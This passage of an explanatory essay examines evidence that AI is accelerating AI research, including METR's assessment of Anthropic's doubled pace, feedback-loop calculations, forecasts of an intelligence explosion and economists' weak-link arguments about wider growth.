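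| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace from AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result across analysis choices | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| Top of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 2.44 |
| Highest result across analysis choices | 2.9 | 2.52 |

The 1.4 for all developers is the result hardest to reconcile with the claim of a doubling. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its own scores the better guide to real ability. Bot Mutiny's account doesn't indicate which explanation METR prefers.

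The estimate depends just as much on the baseline period. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was a third higher than the baseline, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.4. The index may also exaggerate the improvement, because its tasks are easy to check.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that the pace had about doubled, so the view was not unanimous. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read the data wishfully.

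### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute may still have grown quickly, but no faster than before, so the extra progress must have come from better algorithms or data. With training compute growing at its usual rate, a pace of 1.9 requires algorithms to improve about three times as fast as before.

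Ruling out training compute does not show that AI caused the rest of the speedup, because Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, bought more compute for experiments or spent more on data. METR thinks non-AI factors probably contributed to the first speedup in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, which METR calls substantially uncertain.

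By Anthropic's own measure, its AI research has rapidly become more automated. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. The share of Anthropic's AI research at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI had at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work but had not reached AL5 in any area.

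The index measures who does the work, so it gives only a rough idea of the speedup. If AI removed all human effort from 26% of the work and left the rest unchanged, researchers would be 1.35 times as fast. For them to be 12 times as productive, as staff reported in October, AI would also have to make the remaining 74% about 9 times as fast. Anthropic itself warns of the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work.

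According to Infobae, staff told METR in interviews that research advances mainly with AI's help and that fully autonomous AI contributions are still secondary, though METR saw signs that these contributions would soon matter more.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It cautioned that much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of it might therefore not have settled the matter.

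Redaction considerably changed the impression given by an earlier Anthropic document, its August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible to it. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. KSL reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

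The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI's automation of research could plausibly explain this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the papers for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has.

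Anthropic has conflicting incentives, because evidence of fast progress may attract investors but crossing a threshold brings pressure to slow down. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. According to ETV Bharat, he promised a separate Anthropic analysis "in the coming weeks" that would include where the company stands against its policy.

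### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Even at a doubled pace, progress will keep accelerating only if the three factors in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiply to more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated two of the factors and asked how large the third would have to be to meet the condition.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They put the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, the number of Epoch index points that come with each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. The missing factor is how much one more index point adds to research effort. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if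 switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research effort by more than about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and for the end they used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The product of the three factors is then 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

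The comparison is inexact because staff reported the fourfold gain for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The other inputs are no more certain. Each row of the table changes one input and holds the others fixed.

| Input changed | Product of the three factors |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, as in small-scale experiments | 0.21 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year, as in Ho's estimate | 1.18 |
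| Better algorithms add half as much capability when training compute is fixed | 0.28 |
| Researchers are 2 times as productive, not 4 | 0.28 |
| Researchers are 12 times as productive, not 4 | 1.01 |
| Labour counts for 55% of research effort | 0.31 |
| Labour counts for a third of research effort | 0.19 |

Two of the rows exceed 1, but neither is good evidence that the loop already sustains itself. The tenfold estimate covers the whole process of building a model, and research effort on that process may also have grown more than threefold. Staff reported the 12-fold gain for Anthropic's best internal model in October, and that model presumably scores well above Opus 4.8. If the gain is spread over 24 points instead of 16, the product is 0.67.

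Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation treats labour as the only input to research, a weakness the last two rows correct. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If staff overstated it 1.5-fold and labour counts for a third of research effort, the product is only 0.13.

An average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think each point has been adding more to research than the last, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Self-reported gains at Anthropic doubled from 6 to 12 times between mid-2026 and October. Even if labour were the only input to research, that doubling would meet the condition only if it came from 4.5 index points or fewer. At 1.9 times a normal pace of 16 points a year, Anthropic gains 4.5 points in less than two months. Staff reported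 the doubling over "a few months", so it probably doesn't meet the condition either.

### A doubled pace with a weak loop

A product below 1 is compatible with METR's finding, because even a weak feedback loop adds to the ordinary rate of progress as long as developers keep adding chips.

Suppose that new staff and chips increase research effort threefold a year, as before, and that training compute grows fourfold. Better models add to research effort as well, and they improve through both algorithms and training compute. With a return to research of 1, efficiency eventually grows as fast as research effort, which gives:

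growth of efficiency = (growth of staff and chips for research + p × growth of training compute) / (1 − p)

Here p is the product of the three factors, and growth rates are in natural logarithms (1.10 for threefold growth, 1.39 for fourfold). The overall pace of progress is the result plus the growth of training compute, and the table compares it with the pace at p = 0.

| Product of the three factors (p) | Overall pace once growth settles |
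|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.2 times |
| 0.31 | 1.4 times |
| 0.47 | 1.9 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

A product of about 0.47 would be enough to produce the speedup METR measured. This is only a consistency check, because Anthropic's rate of progress has not had time to settle and part of the speedup has other causes. If that rate is still far from where it will settle, the true product could be higher.

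The formula also implies that progress depends heavily on the chip supply, since at any product below 1, progress would slow down if staff and chips stopped growing. The pace rises steeply at high values of the product, so an increase from 0.56 to 0.8 more than doubles the pace.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, considers it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She reads it as evidence that AI already makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, and thinks that hiring any number of people would probably not have had the same effect.

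If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Her argument holds only if METR's doubling is real and mostly due to AI, and if researchers' productivity keeps rising faster than ideas get harder to find.

A simple calculation shows what a date within a year would require. Suppose AI progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and its speed doubles again each time a developer makes a fixed amount of further progress, measured in years of progress at the old speed.

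| Progress needed for the next doubling of the pace | Progress needed for each later doubling | Time taken by the next three doublings | Time for all further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | The same | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | 1 year |
| 2 years | The same | 12, 6 and 3 months | 2 years |
| 2 years | 1.5 times as much as the one before | 12, 9 and 6.75 months | 4 years |
| 2 years | Twice as much as the one before | 12, 12 and 12 months | No end |

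For everything to happen within a year, the pace would have to double again within about six months, and each later doubling would have to take half as long as the one before. METR's data suggest that the last doubling took about a year, and that Anthropic made as much progress in that year as it would have made in about two years at the old rate. That is closer to the second row, but the data don't yet distinguish the second row from the third or fourth.

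Even in the first row, Anthropic would have made only three years of progress after ten and a half months. Nearly all the rest would come in the last six weeks, when the pace would double every few days or weeks. Experiments and training runs would have to speed up just as much. At a company whose training runs take 100 days, those six weeks are the part of the extrapolation most vulnerable to a shortage of computing power.

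METR saw no "evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would prevent further progress, according to the Indian Express, and Infobae specifies that this covers algorithms, compute and data over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks of the assessment. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether METR considered the shortage of compute for experiments, which features prominently in the economic models.

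### The case from diminishing returns

Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he denies that this leads to runaway progress, because he argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that developers may need better AI just to maintain it.

The Epoch index illustrates the first claim, because a gain of 16 points a year takes a 12-fold increase in effective compute every year. The index rises in a straight line because the inputs keep multiplying, and if any of them stops growing, the yearly gains shrink.

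Cotra agrees with Naam's second claim but draws a different conclusion. Her estimate of a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity already allows for diminishing returns, and she thinks AI has been overcoming them. Naam could answer that if a gain of that size only keeps the pace level, the loop is weak. Settling this requires knowing whether the pace at Anthropic is still rising or has stayed near 2 since early 2026, and the three new models since July are too few to tell.

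Naam also argued in September that the public data showed no runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens that part of his case because it reported a doubling at one leading company. It doesn't refute his estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. He used the model of Cunningham and colleagues, and the table of changed inputs contains values close to his 0.1 to 0.2. But such a weak loop would raise the overall pace only 1.1- to 1.25-fold once growth settled. METR's main estimate of AI's contribution is 1.72-fold, so Naam's figure fits only if the true speedup is near the bottom of METR's range or if AI caused much less of it than METR thinks.

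In direct comparisons, AI systems do better than researchers on some tasks and worse on others. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test of decisions in AI research, in which Mythos Preview beat humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. They also report that models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but usually fail at complex debugging.

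Politics could slow the loop even if it proved technically strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. The cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years, more than a tenth of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Such cancellations matter most if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because the faster pace then lasts only as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

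## From faster AI research to faster technology in general

Even if AI research speeds up a great deal, medicine, energy and manufacturing may not keep pace. Still, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow AI down. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes a similar but narrower forecast of a "compressed 21st century", in which AI brings 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

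### How better AI would produce more inventions

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the human research workforce, which grows about 4% a year, with the research effort AI can supply, which they estimate grows at least 25-fold a year. Each year, developers can run about ten times as many copies of an equally capable model on the same chips, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold.

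AI's contribution would stay small until shortly before it became dominant. If AI supplied 1% as much research effort as people do, it would supply 25% as much a year later and more than six times as much a year after that.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a version of the Jones equation to calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. In their cautious scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about 10-million-fold over the decade.

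That margin accounts only for thinking, but a new kind of battery also needs laboratory tests, a pilot plant, building permits and a factory. To allow for such steps, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the growth they require to 10,000-fold, still far below 10 million.

This allowance is a guess, and it assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If it can't, the CES formula puts a limit on how far effort can rise. If thinking and physical work have equal weights and the amount of physical work stays fixed, effort can rise 600-fold only if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is at least about 0.9. Physical work would probably grow over ten years, which would relax the limit, but a large surplus of thinking does not remove it.

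### Weak links

Economists also call this kind of bottleneck a weak link. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the three economists found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that bottlenecks might prevent this.

If AI made the steps that take up 90% of a technology's development time instant, development would be only ten times faster, as with the work of a single researcher. A century of progress in a decade is also a tenfold speedup, so if the steps have to happen one after another, the forecast requires AI to speed up steps that take up at least 90% of the present development time.

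Economists often use computers to illustrate how rapid progress in one technology can have a much smaller effect on overall productivity. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, including while electrification, the combustion engine and the internet were spreading.

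The same CES formula gives a rough idea of how much AI could add to the whole economy. Suppose AI supplied unlimited amounts of some tasks, which make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of the economy that AI supplies without limit | Output at σ = 0.2 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.8 |
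|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the share of software in the US) | 1.005 times | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |

One of Jones's illustrative calculations matches the middle row at σ = 0.2. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that he calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%.

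The economists' caution depends heavily on σ. In the table, automating 90% of the economy less than doubles output when σ is 0.2 but multiplies it by 10,000 when σ is 0.8. The value of σ may also be higher over the long run, as with labour and capital in factories. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

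Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the growth in US business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Better machines helped mainly because firms kept using them for more kinds of work. The estimate is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms automated each year, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

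They then simulate future growth, which reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating and income becomes infinite around 2060. Even then, growth accelerates slowly because it depends on automating the last weak links. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because he thinks automation will come sooner.

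### Working around the slow steps

Thinking does the least to speed up physical experiments, human trials, construction and getting permission. Lack of permission can stop a project that has money and engineers, as it did with the cancelled data centres.

A slow step delays progress but doesn't always lower its rate. Suppose every drug trial takes seven years. AI's first new drugs then arrive seven years late, but a company that runs ten times as many trials at once eventually gets ten times as many results a year. The rate then depends on how many patients, clinics and inspectors are available. When each discovery builds on the last, however, the waiting time does limit the rate, because the trials must run one after another and only one fits in a decade.

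MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reorganise research around the slow steps. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to design the most informative ones and analyse the results. AI systems could also reanalyse existing data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. People could move into running experiments, and robots could take over later. They expect the shift to robots to start gradually because people would have to help build the first capable ones.

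They also argue that the overall pace is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could provide a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. This is their main disagreement with the economists, who treat different kinds of work as complements. A hundred years of progress in mathematics doesn't make up for a missing power line, so the number of new ideas could rise tenfold while living standards rose slowly.

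Uneven progress could still be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about new weapons and about decisions that institutions would have to make too quickly, and rapid progress in a few fields would be enough to cause both. Jones agrees that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up the risks. Someone who uses AI to break one essential link, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage without automating anything else.

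### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI research could speed up much more than the economy, because the feedback loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, while economic output depends on broad ones. AI can practise a task thousands of times if a program can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. Tasks such as running a hospital or negotiating a contract offer far fewer quick, reliable checks.

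For broad capabilities to accelerate too, they must keep benefiting from better algorithms. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the yearly output of new algorithmic ideas by 1.1%. Algorithms then accelerate, because the increase exceeds 1%. But if the same rise weakens the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities by 0.2%, the net increase is only 0.9%, and broad capabilities do not accelerate. A shortage of data on messy, real-world tasks could weaken the effect in this way.

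Cunningham and colleagues suggest that narrow progress could also help with the messy tasks, because a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives that found little sign of a broad effect. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

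### Have discoveries accelerated?

If AI is already speeding up innovation, public records of discoveries should show it. In METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration is in security vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could use to break into software. The last column of the table scales the 2026 count up to a full year.

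| Software | Vulnerabilities in all of 2025 | Vulnerabilities in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data over networks) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

The counts overstate the growth in the vulnerabilities that matter most. Serious vulnerabilities have generally increased less than minor ones, and the number known to have been exploited has grown far more slowly, although attacks often come months or years after a vulnerability is reported. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's 2026 reports credit AI. Some of the increase may come from companies spending more on ordinary security work because they fear AI-assisted attackers.

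METR found that mathematics research has probably accelerated, though the acceleration is hard to measure. The monthly number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found in June that papers did not contain more results than in 2022 and that theorems did not contain fewer errors.

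Open problems that mathematicians listed before AI could solve them are a better test. AI helped to resolve three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which it helped to refute in three or more dimensions. Mathematicians had been resolving just under two a year from one list, Ben Green's 100 open problems. METR calls this weak evidence because the numbers are so small.

Noah Smith reports a later and more striking result in a November post on Noahpinion. He quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a $1 million reward each, in 88 hours. Patel expects similar progress in AI research, because its results are also easy to check. But 88 hours is elapsed time, and the work could have used a handful of chips or many thousands. METR doesn't give compute costs for the earlier results either. Without the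 costs, nobody can tell how many such problems AI could solve at once, or whether experiments in AI research would be as cheap as attempts at a proof.

Progress in algorithms has not clearly accelerated, although algorithms matter most for the feedback loop. METR followed seven long-running records, including chess programs, data compression and the NanoGPT speedrun. Stockfish gained a steady 50 or so rating points a year, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved the best known results on five optimisation problems at trivial cost.

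One possible reason is that AI companies are finding better algorithms and keeping them secret, which would fit METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Another is that people have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on other searches. In April, Anthropic offered up to $100 million of credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview.

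### From written code to released software

Software development shows where the gains from faster tasks fade on the way to a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' output changed. The table covers developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone.

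| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, since people still have to review the changes and decide what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which is close to the pessimistic end of the table for the whole economy.

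The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

These results cover past tools and public projects, and leave out most software that companies build for their own use. AI companies can also use new code without finding customers for it, so the fading of gains in app stores is weak evidence about AI research. The fading matters more for forecasts of the wider economy, where an invention has to reach people to have an effect.

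### Competition for chips

AI scientists in other fields would compete for chips with AI research and customers. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a significant fraction of AI, but not all of it, will work on research. They imagine starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert researchers, compared with about ten million human ones. The table shows how long the AI workforce would take to match the human one, and how much longer it would take with only a tenth as many chips.

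| Yearly growth in AI research effort | Time to match ten million researchers | Extra delay with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 25-fold (efficiency and chips both grow at recent rates) | 17 months | 9 months |
| 5-fold (the cautious scenario) | 34 months | 17 months |
| 2.5-fold (only the number of chips grows) | 60 months | 30 months |

Competition for chips therefore matters most if efficiency gains slow down. It would also get worse if AI simulated experiments instead of running them physically, because simulations need computing power too.

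Companies will probably give their chips to whichever use pays best. An AI company that expects automated research to improve its next model has a reason to put that work ahead of materials science or medicine, where the returns come later and go partly to others. Other fields might then have to wait for chips even after AI could do their research. Once laboratory capacity became the bottleneck in those fields, extra AI scientists would be worth less there, and the chips would be more useful elsewhere.
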